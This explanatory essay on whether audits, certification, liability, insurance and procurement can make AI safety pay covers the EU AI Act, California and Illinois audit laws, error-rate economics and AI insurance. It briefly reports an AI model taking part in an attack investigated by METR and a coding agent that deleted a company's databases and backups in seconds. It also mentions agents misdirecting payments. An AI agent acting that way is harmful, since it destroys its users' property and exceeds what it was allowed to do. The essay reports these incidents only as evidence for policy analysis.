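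For most of the high-risk uses that the EU AI Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, the company assesses its own system, though buyers could easily assume that the CE mark means an outsider has tested it. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. An assessment also covers only the system's intended purpose. A general-purpose chatbot isn't usually high-risk in itself, so a household can't use the mark to choose between ChatGPT and Claude.

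An auditor can also check a developer's claims about its own models and safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would require such checks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an evaluator would read the developer's full risk report, have access to its most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with any of the main claims and whether the developer had removed anything important from the public version.

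An outside audit is only as useful as the claims it covers. If a developer claims that its model scored below a danger threshold, an auditor can confirm the score without confirming that the threshold is set correctly. Audits also vary in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short examination of a system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Without a scale like this, "independently audited" could describe an audit at either end of that range.

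| What the examiner checks | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A management process | ISO/IEC 42001 | How often the product fails |
| A product | EU conformity assessment | Whether an outsider tested it, and whether it is safe for other purposes |
| A developer's claims | Review of a risk report | Whether the claims cover the buyer's own risks |

The accounting firm that wants an agent to process invoices could find a vendor with all three and still not know how many payments the agent would misdirect.

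### How many unsafe products can pass?

No examiner catches every unsafe product, but an imperfect certificate can still keep safe ones on the market. In the earlier example, a safe assistant was worth $30 a month to buyers and cost $18 to provide, while an unsafe one was worth $10 and cost $5. Sellers of safe assistants left the market if they made up less than 40% of it.

Suppose that only 30% are safe, and that a certificate costs the seller $2 per customer. Every seller applies, every safe one passes, and a share f of the unsafe ones pass by mistake. Buyers will pay the average value of a certified assistant, which is

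price = (0.3 × 30 + 0.7f × 10) / (0.3 + 0.7f)

With the certificate, a safe seller's costs are $20, so it stays in the market only if the price is at least $20. Because $20 is halfway between $10 and $30, at least half of the certified assistants must be safe. So 0.7f can be at most 0.3, and f can be at most 3/7, or about 43%.

| Unsafe applicants that pass | Certified assistants that are safe | Price | Safe seller's profit per customer |
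|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $30.00 | $10.00 |
| 10% | 81% | $26.22 | $6.22 |
| 25% | 63% | $22.63 | $2.63 |
| 43% | 50% | $20.00 | $0 |
| 60% | 42% | $18.33 | −$1.67 |
| 100% | 30% | $16.00 | −$4.00 |

A certifier that wrongly passed a quarter of unsafe applicants would therefore still keep safe sellers in this market, but it wouldn't give them enough reason to stay safe. Suppose 20% of unsafe applicants pass, which makes the price $23.64 and a safe seller's profit $3.64. A seller that dropped its safeguards would have a 20% chance of passing and earning $16.64. Otherwise it would sell without a certificate for $10 and earn $5. On average it would earn $7.33, about twice its profit from staying safe. Staying safe is more profitable only if fewer than about 9.5% of unsafe applicants pass.

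These limits assume that sellers are all the same size, apply only once, and pay for the certificate only if they pass. They also assume that buyers know how often the certifier makes mistakes. If buyers wrongly thought it made none, they would pay $30 for any certified assistant. Safe sellers would then survive no matter how many unsafe ones passed, but buyers would overpay. If the certifier mistakenly failed a fifth of safe sellers, the 43% limit would fall to 34%.

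Even an honest certifier could easily exceed these limits, because rare failures are hard to detect. Suppose the safe assistants fail in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the unsafe ones in 2 of every 10,000, like those of vendors A and B. The certifier passes any assistant that gets through 3,000 test conversations without a failure. About 74% of the safe assistants and 55% of the unsafe ones would pass. Only 37% of certified assistants would be safe, and the safe sellers would leave. With 10,000 test conversations, 54% of certified assistants would be safe, which is just enough to keep safe sellers in business. However, nearly two thirds of the safe assistants would fail the test.

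### When the company pays its own examiner

An examiner may also approve an unsafe product to keep a client. Suppose an examiner earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for six years. A critical report could cost it $3 million. If it approves an unsafe product instead, there may be a 10% chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it $20 million in lost business. The expected cost of approval is therefore $2 million, so approval is more profitable.

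Many audit rules forbid companies from making the fee depend on the result. That prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but it doesn't remove the conflict in this example, where the auditor gets the same fee for either report but worries about losing the next contract. Checks on the auditor's work could remove that conflict. If they raised the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected cost of approving the unsafe system would be $4 million, and the auditor would be better off financially by reporting honestly.

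Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this kind of remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent technicians who took their own measurements found that 59% did.

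The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians rechecked a random sample of the auditors' readings, and more accurate auditors earned more in the second year. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a pollution limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

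Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the experiment introduced several changes together, so we can't tell how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The rechecks may be the hardest part to copy for AI, because two experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was dangerous, while a technician can check a chimney reading by putting a second instrument in the same chimney.

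A lenient certificate can even be a bad sign. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Edelman compared websites that paid a company called TRUSTe for a privacy seal with other popular sites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked sites for harmful downloads and signed up with email addresses to see if spam followed. Of the sites with a seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

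The seal probably attracted dubious sites rather than making any site worse. Those sites had a lot to gain from looking respectable, while well-known companies had little need of a seal. If untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to apply, and every applicant passed, the figures would look like Edelman's. In the calculation for AI assistants, every safe seller applied. If many of them don't, the certifier has to be much stricter.

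SiteAdvisor's ratings covered spam and harmful software more than privacy policies, so some of the untrustworthy sites may have met TRUSTe's rules. Customers who took the seal as a sign of a trustworthy site were still misled. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual check in more than 1,000 cases. Edelman found that sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average. Paid certification can therefore work if the certifier is strict enough about whom it accepts.

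AI evaluators can depend on a company without charging it a fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. It still published damaging findings. But an evaluator that can't afford an investigation without the company's help may struggle to investigate a company that refuses.

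Anthropic's proposed law includes a partial remedy. Governments would fund evaluators directly or arrange a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on one developer. This resembles the central payment of auditors in Gujarat, but the proposal doesn't include the random assignment used there.

### What California's laws do

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It creates a category of auditor called an "independent verification organization", which the state recognises as an expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish the criteria for recognition and decide what would justify withdrawing it, such as a conflict of interest.

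Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. Those that do may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law also requires the agency to state on its website that publishing the criteria is not a recommendation of any AI system, so a company that advertised its product as "approved by California" would be misleading its customers.

The signed law also doesn't define a safe system. A version from July would have set up a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members couldn't have enough expertise to cover everything from healthcare to cyber-security. The final version replaces the commission with working groups of engineers from competing AI companies, safety experts and others, who will help to identify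 standards. Each recognised organisation must report its methods to the state every year, but doesn't have to publish its findings on any particular system.

Earlier drafts of the law would have given developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first draft made certification a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

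Suppose a man takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a certified chatbot's advice and sues the developer. Under the first draft, the developer might have defeated his claim by producing the certificate. Under the second, he would have had to overcome a presumption that the developer had been careful. Now a court can consider the audit alongside other evidence, including evidence that the auditor missed something obvious.

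A strong legal defence would have made developers want certificates even if no customer cared about them. But it would also have given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the losses from its mistakes. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the final law as a voluntary and flexible framework, so developers may ignore it unless large customers or insurers ask for the audits.

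The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the signed text. Auditors may not examine their own work or companies in which they have a financial interest. They also may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company within the past year. As with SB 813, the company may pay for the audit, and registration is not an endorsement.

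An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The signed version bans them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later may still be reluctant to upset it.

AB 1405 requires each audit report to describe its limitations, including any evidence the auditor couldn't get. This could be the most useful part of the report for a buyer, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company it examined. A bank could demand a copy before signing a contract, while a household would have to rely on whatever the company chose to publish.

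### Illinois, the White House and the EU

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It applies to the same large companies as California's SB 53 and, like that law, makes them publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied with these rules.

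The auditor must see the unredacted versions of documents that the company has published with redactions, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Buyers will therefore get more information from an Illinois audit than from one under either California law.

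The audit still mainly checks compliance, so a company that promises weak tests and carries them out could pass. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and only a few developers are large enough to need one, so losing a single client could seriously hurt an auditor. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity may deter a company like it more than the fine.

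President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

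The outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests would meet this standard if it caught half. The reports go to the board committee rather than to customers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, so results from different companies may not be comparable.

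On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force has met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A single auditor for all six companies could at least apply the same standard to each, but the companies have no legal duty to follow the accord.

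The EU's rules have legal force, but buyers will have to wait for the duties on high-risk systems. These were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. They were delayed partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

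| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the examiner? | Who gets the findings? | When does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer | No duty to publish | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | The audited company | The audited company | January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large | The developer | The public, with redactions | January 2028 |
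| White House accord | No | The developer, so far | The company's board | Already signed |
| EU conformity assessment | Yes, for high-risk systems | Often no outside examiner | Buyers see a declaration and a mark | December 2027 or August 2028 |

None of these schemes assigns auditors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### Regulatory markets

A more ambitious proposal would make private examiners into regulators. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggested that a government should set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private companies to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these companies to write the detailed rules and check that the developer followed them. The companies would compete for clients, and the government would supervise them and withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the results.

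The main argument for private regulators is that governments can't keep up with AI. A private regulator could pay engineers more than a government department can and change its rules within weeks, and competition would give it a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies, although the proposal would also bind its rivals.

Some supporters of SB 813 described it similarly, saying the state would set goals and independent experts would verify that AI systems meet them. The signed law neither requires developers to use a verifier nor sets any result they must achieve, and both are essential to a regulatory market. A draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 is closer to such a market. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would make large developers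 hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, and a federal centre could discipline verifiers or revoke their licences.

Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The record of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei has suggested as a model for AI regulation, shows the danger. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that some Boeing employees representing the FAA had failed to pass on important information. Private AI regulators would be separate from the companies they oversee, which should help, but one with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if it upset one of them enough to leave.

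Developers could also shop around for a lenient regulator. Suppose each licensed regulator wrongly approves 20% of unsafe systems, and a developer can try again elsewhere without telling anyone that it failed. If the regulators' mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least one approval from three attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 49%

That exceeds the 43% at which safe sellers leave the market in the earlier example, although each regulator alone is well below it. Requiring regulators to report every failed application to the government would make this much harder. Random assignment would prevent it altogether, but would also end the competition among regulators for clients that gives the proposal its main advantages.

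The government could also pay private regulators in the wrong way. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled this mathematically in *Both Eyes Open*. If regulators earned a bounty for each unsafe developer they caught, developers would learn to behave well when regulators were watching closely. Regulators would then earn fewer bounties and have less reason to invest in better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught.

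Someone has to find out what a regulator missed, and the tests may not be good enough for that. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, trade associations opposing AB 1405 called today's AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures. Their opposition to the bill gave them a reason to stress the problem, but researchers who study benchmarks have similar complaints.

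The government could hardly judge the private regulators by their results in preventing catastrophes. If one of them oversaw three developers for five years without a disaster, that would be only 15 developer-years of evidence. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, each developer's chance of causing a disaster could still be as high as 18% a year. A careless regulator would probably have the same clean record as a careful one. It would be more sensible to start by judging regulators on harms that happen often enough to count, such as agents making unauthorised payments.

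## Can liability, insurance and procurement put a price on safety?

Even a buyer who knew exactly how dangerous each AI system was would have little selfish reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled this mathematically. In their model, the most a household will pay for an AI system is

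price = value of using it − expected harm to the user

The formula doesn't include harm to everyone else, because a household suffers that harm whether or not it buys. Households may know and worry about the harm, but this doesn't affect whether the developer releases the system.

Suppose an assistant is worth $30 a month to its user but does the user $5 of harm a month on average. A fully informed user would pay up to $25 a month. If each subscription also did a millionth of a cent of harm a month to each of the world's eight billion people, for instance by making fraud slightly more common, that harm would total $80 a month. Users would still buy the assistant, even though each subscription would cause the world a net loss of $55 a month.

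### Making the developer pay

The law can change this by making the developer liable, meaning it must compensate the people its product harms. A developer that expected to pay the $80 would have to charge more than any user would accept, so it would withdraw the assistant or make it safer.

Wentworth's *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates liability with a railway whose steam trains sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. If the railway has to pay for the fires, it will keep running trains as long as they are worth more than the crops they burn. A ban would stop the trains even then. Wentworth thinks liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a widely sold product, he thinks that is the maker, because some users will always be careless or malicious.

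A commenter on the post objected that the damage from malice has practically no limit, so a single extreme event could bankrupt a company whose product did more good than harm overall. Bankruptcy also limits what liability can achieve, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster has probability p and would do damage D, and the company has assets A, its expected payment is

p × min(D, A)

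where min(D, A) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has $100 billion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer's is only $100 million. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth $1 billion to society, but a developer that cared only about money would not pay for it. It would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $500 billion to lose. A company's stock-market value is a poor guide to that amount, because much of it is expected future profit, which could vanish after a disaster.

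The developer also has no reason to make the disaster smaller unless the damage falls below what it can pay. Halving the damage to $500 billion would be worth $500 million to society, but the developer would still lose its $100 billion if the disaster happened.

Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a developer able to pay for all the harm it causes may still take too little care if it underestimates the risk. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their systems do to others. If the developer in the example believed that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000, its expected liability would be $100 million even with unlimited assets, and it would again refuse the precaution.

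### Proving who caused the harm

These calculations also assume that victims can prove their case. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes how Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, sued Google for $110 million. The company claimed it lost $24 million in sales in 2024 because Google's AI-generated search results wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The error is fairly easy to trace because it appeared in public under Google's name, but it may still be hard to show how many customers left because of it.

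National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents a critical detail in a patient's record. The doctor misses the mistake, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. The family could blame the doctor, the hospital, the company that sold the note-taker or the developer of the underlying model, and each of them could blame another.

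If most victims can't prove their case, liability is too weak even for small harms. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice does $50,000 of harm to each of 100 people, and five of them win in court. The developer pays $250,000 for $5 million of harm. Courts could correct this by multiplying each award by 20. Wentworth generally opposes damages above the actual harm, but concedes they might make sense when few victims bring a claim. The multiple is hard to choose because nobody counts the people who never sue.

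The victim often has to show negligence as well, meaning that the company didn't take reasonable care. (Under California's SB 813, an audit can be evidence on this point but doesn't settle it.) The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier for people harmed by AI, then withdrew it in 2025. A separate EU directive on defective products is due to apply from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. An injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court may presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. Businesses can't claim under this directive, so it wouldn't help a European company in Wolf River's position.

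### How an insurer would price safety

A company that might have to pay for harm can buy insurance, and the insurer then has a reason to find out how safe its AI is. In a simple case,

premium = number of uses × failure rate × average cost of a failure × (1 + loading)

where the loading covers the insurer's expenses, profit and margin for error.

The accounting firm in the earlier example handles 60,000 invoices a year. If the average failure costs $200 and the loading is 30%, the premium for an agent that fails 3.0% of the time, the rate for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's simulated office work, is $468,000 a year. For an agent that fails 1% of the time, it is $156,000. The firm could pay up to $312,000 a year more for the safer agent without being worse off, and its purchasing manager wouldn't have to read a system card to know this.

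However, Astra's rate in the replayed coding tasks was 0.063%, which would make the premium about $9,800. An insurer can't quote a sensible price when its two best estimates differ by a factor of 48, so it needs records of actual losses. With 100 claims, the true rate is probably within about 20% of the observed one, but with only four it could be anywhere from a quarter of the observed rate to two and a half times as high. The records also become less useful whenever the vendor replaces the model.

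Insurers also need losses to be largely independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all the customers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it affects them all, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays $10 billion in about one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error (*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

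Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, consider this the only new problem AI poses for insurers, and find no product that covers it. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that insurers could pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose value if a specified disaster happens. Investors would still need an estimate of how likely the disaster is.

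### What insurers offered in 2026

Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they have begun to remove it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, arising from generative AI. The definition of generative AI in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has written an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged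 use of AI. National Law Review notes that broad wording can backfire, because courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

It isn't yet clear how many policies will contain these exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use them, but the effect may not be visible until customers renew their policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called exclusions a "backward step" and plans to recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. A blanket exclusion doesn't reward safety, because careful and careless companies lose the same cover.

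Specialist policies could reward safety. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where they found a public position on a threat, it was covered in 53% of cases, ambiguous in 28% and excluded in 20%. They relied on marketing material and public filings rather than signed contracts, so the real cover is probably narrower. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans a policy that would suit the accounting firm. From January 2027 it would cover small and medium-sized American businesses for losses such as misdirected transactions, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

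Buyers still need to read a policy's conditions. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The agent had valid credentials, so a policy designed for break-ins might not pay.

The gap is much larger for AI developers. Munich Re, which insures against errors by AI models, offers up to $50 million. Specialist insurers say the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. These companies have an interest in making the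 risk sound large, but even a tenth of AIUC's figure would be 200 times Munich Re's limit.

A coverage limit weakens the insurer's interest in safety just as limited assets weaken the developer's. With a limit of $50 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the insurer expects to pay $50,000 whether the disaster costs $50 million or $1 trillion. The premium can therefore reflect the chance of a catastrophe but not the size of the losses above the limit. Some industry officials want the US government to cover losses beyond what companies can pay. That would help victims, but it wouldn't give developers any more reason to be careful unless the government charged riskier developers more.

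### AIUC-1

AIUC has also written AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents. Rune Kvist, a co-founder who used to work at Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less if their car has airbags. The standard has more than 50 requirements, and certified vendors undergo yearly audits and quarterly technical tests. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a policy backed by the standard, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. AIUC does not appear to have published any claims data showing that certified agents cause fewer losses.

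In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that somebody has tested the agent, but has doubts about the incentives. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses its own auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that certifying dangerous agents would cost the company money in insurance claims.

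That is a better safeguard than most certifiers can offer, but it may be weaker than it sounds. Leung and colleagues list AIUC among the agencies that sell policies backed by other insurers. The backing insurer usually bears most of the losses, so AIUC's own stake depends on its contract with that insurer. A cautious buyer could ask what share of each claim AIUC itself pays.

Insurers have helped raise safety standards before. Riedenstein writes that in the 2010s they became nervous about cyber-attacks because they couldn't assess the risk, and that measures such as a second login step became standard as a result. An insurer can check for this step in minutes, and the step is known to stop a common kind of attack. Few AI safety measures are as easy to check and as clearly effective.

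### Buyers who can set terms

Large organisations can also demand evidence directly through procurement, the formal process of choosing suppliers and agreeing contracts. A household could not afford a $2 million evaluation, but it would cost a government department with 500,000 staff only $4 per employee. If the vendor improves the model in response, its other customers benefit too.

The US government has written some demands of this kind into its purchasing rules. In April 2025 its Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to use contracts that prevent vendors from training public models on government data without consent and that let agencies monitor a system's performance and risks. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits, a companion memorandum requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight. A December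 2025 memorandum also requires agencies buying language models to ask for documents such as a system card.

A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published voluntary model contract clauses for agencies. The clauses require the supplier to manage risks, keep records and cooperate with audits. Large companies impose similar terms. Microsoft's data-protection rules for its suppliers have included a section on AI since 2024. The section requires suppliers to red-team their AI systems and fix any weaknesses before deployment.

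Buyers ask for what they need themselves. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI vendors have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep up sales. An indemnity gives the vendor a reason to prevent failures that cost the customer money, but not those that harm strangers who never sue.

Governments are better placed to demand protection for outsiders, because those outsiders include their own citizens. But they don't always want more safeguards, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. The December memorandum was mainly meant to make models truthful and politically neutral.

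### The case for testing before release

When nobody knows how harmful a system will be, a regulator could tax its expected harm at release instead of waiting for lawsuits. Guerreiro and colleagues show why this is difficult. The tax must rise with a developer's optimism to offset it, but the regulator can't observe what the developer believes, so an optimistic developer could pretend to be worried and pay less.

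They conclude that the regulator should control the release itself, in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the system can go on general sale or needs a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this gives the best result for society even if the developer is too optimistic or couldn't pay for the damage.

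The size of the trial matters because trial users can cause harm too. In the model, the chance that a trial with µ users reveals how dangerous the system is equals

(µ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that would make this certain, and α determines how quickly the chance rises. Suppose κ is 1 million and α is ½. Suppose also that the information would be worth $40 million, and each trial user does $100 more harm than good on average.

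| Trial users | Chance of learning the risk | Expected value of the information | Harm during the trial | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| 40,000 | 20% | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| 160,000 | 40% | $16 million | $16 million | $0 |

The best trial would have 40,000 users. A developer that counted only half the harm would choose 160,000, and society would gain nothing from the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want the regulator to require the trial and set its size. Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, Britain's regulator began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 others have followed.

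The approach suits harms that appear fairly quickly among ordinary users, such as unauthorised payments. A trial with 40,000 users would probably miss a very rare failure, and a single malicious user could do enormous damage during the trial. The approach also assumes that a regulator can stop the harm by withdrawing the system. That isn't possible once people have downloaded a model's files, so the regulator would have to make its final decision on an openly available model before release.

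Compulsory testing could also protect large companies from competition. A $20 million test would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company with $20 billion, but 40% from one with $50 million. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves warn that high compliance costs could stifle innovation and that dominant companies may shape the rules in their own favor. SB 53 exempts small developers from its main duties, which reduces their burden but also exempts any small developer with a dangerous model. Insurance can also favor large companies. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament whom Riedenstein quotes, worries that small European companies will lose out if insurers lead on AI safety.

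A law can also make a bad test permanent. If legislators had required a high score on one of today's saturated benchmarks, nearly every model would pass, and developers could cite the result as proof that they had been careful. Legislators could instead name the harms they want to prevent and let an agency choose the tests. The agency could replace a test when it stopped being useful, but each change would add to the costs that small companies find hardest to bear.
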